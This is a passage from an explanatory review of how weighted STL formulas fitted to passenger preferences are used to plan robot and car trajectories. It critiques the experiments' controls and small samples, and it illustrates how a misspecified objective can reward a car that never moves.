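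Near-ties are another reason to choose the weights carefully. In 2023, Karagulle and colleagues justified their 5% condition on score gaps partly by arguing that weights that separate the pairs well should lead to controllers that reflect the preferences more robustly.

### The robot experiment with flipped preferences

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues tested the full process, from answers to trajectories, on the robot navigation task. They drew ten random weight valuations, planned a trajectory for each with a toolbox called PyTeLo, and formed five pairs of trajectories. They then used three sets of answers: the original set, one with a single answer flipped, and one with all five flipped. For each set, they fitted the weights with the integer program and planned the trajectory with the highest weighted score.

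The three resulting trajectories differ visibly. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method responds even to small changes in preference.

The experiment lacks a comparison needed to support that conclusion. If all the weights are free, this formula has roughly a hundred, and five answers leave most of them undetermined, so two fits to the same answers could also lead to different trajectories. Fitting each set of answers several times would show whether the trajectories differ more between sets than within them. The paper also doesn't report how many of the five answers each formula matched. That number matters most for the third set, because the template may be unable to represent some reversed preferences.

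Even with those additions, the experiment would show only that trajectories change with the answers, because nobody looked at the three routes and said which they preferred.

### From recorded rides to new ones

A formula can rank recorded rides well and still be a poor target for a planner. The recorded rides are all attempts at normal driving, by a person or a simulator, so a formula can rank them well without penalising absurd behaviour. A planner searches for the highest score, and may find it in behaviour that is absurd.

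In the running example, a car that never moves can get the highest possible score. With weights of 1/3 and 1, ride A scores 1. A car that stays parked 7 m from the pedestrian has margins of 5 on both rules, so it scores 1.67. No ride can score higher, because speed can't fall below zero. The template has no clause about reaching a destination, and people ranking rides that all cross the road wouldn't notice the omission.

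In 2024, the Michigan group built a controller for the pedestrian crossing and found a less extreme version of this. Their template did include a destination. When the planner maximised only the weighted score, the simulated car slowed down or steered to the edge of its lane to get further from the pedestrian, which drivers seldom do. The group therefore added a penalty to the objective for departing from one of the passenger's recorded drives, and constrained the weighted score to be positive. In one test, the planned rides obeyed the distance rule even though the recorded drive broke it.

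Four people then tried the system using a monitor, steering wheel and pedals. Each recorded some drives, answered up to 20 comparison questions and judged the planned rides without being told which were which. Three of the four preferred the main planned ride to one that balanced the two terms differently, which they found unnatural. But three of the four also preferred their own recorded drive to the planned ride, because it seemed smoother. The researchers suspect the simplified vehicle model caused this, since the simulated car could not follow the plan exactly and moved jerkily.

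With four people, a split of at least three to one in a given direction happens by chance 31% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence. The participants also didn't judge any rides planned from plain STL or from another person's weights, so the study can't show whether personal weights improved anything. As of late 2026, it appears to be the only study in which people judged behaviour planned from a weighted STL formula fitted to their own answers. Karlsson and colleagues had asked people to judge rides generated with STL, but those rides followed three fixed styles.

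In a better test, the system would plan its best ride after each fit, ask the passenger to compare it with the best recorded ride, and refit the weights with the new answer included. Karagulle and colleagues proposed this kind of loop in 2024 and noted that it requires planning in almost real time.

Such a loop would also expose faults in the template. The parked car would lose its first comparison, and no weights could reproduce that answer, because the parked car's margins are at least as large as those of every other ride in the example. The engineer would learn from that one question that the formula needs a clause about arriving.
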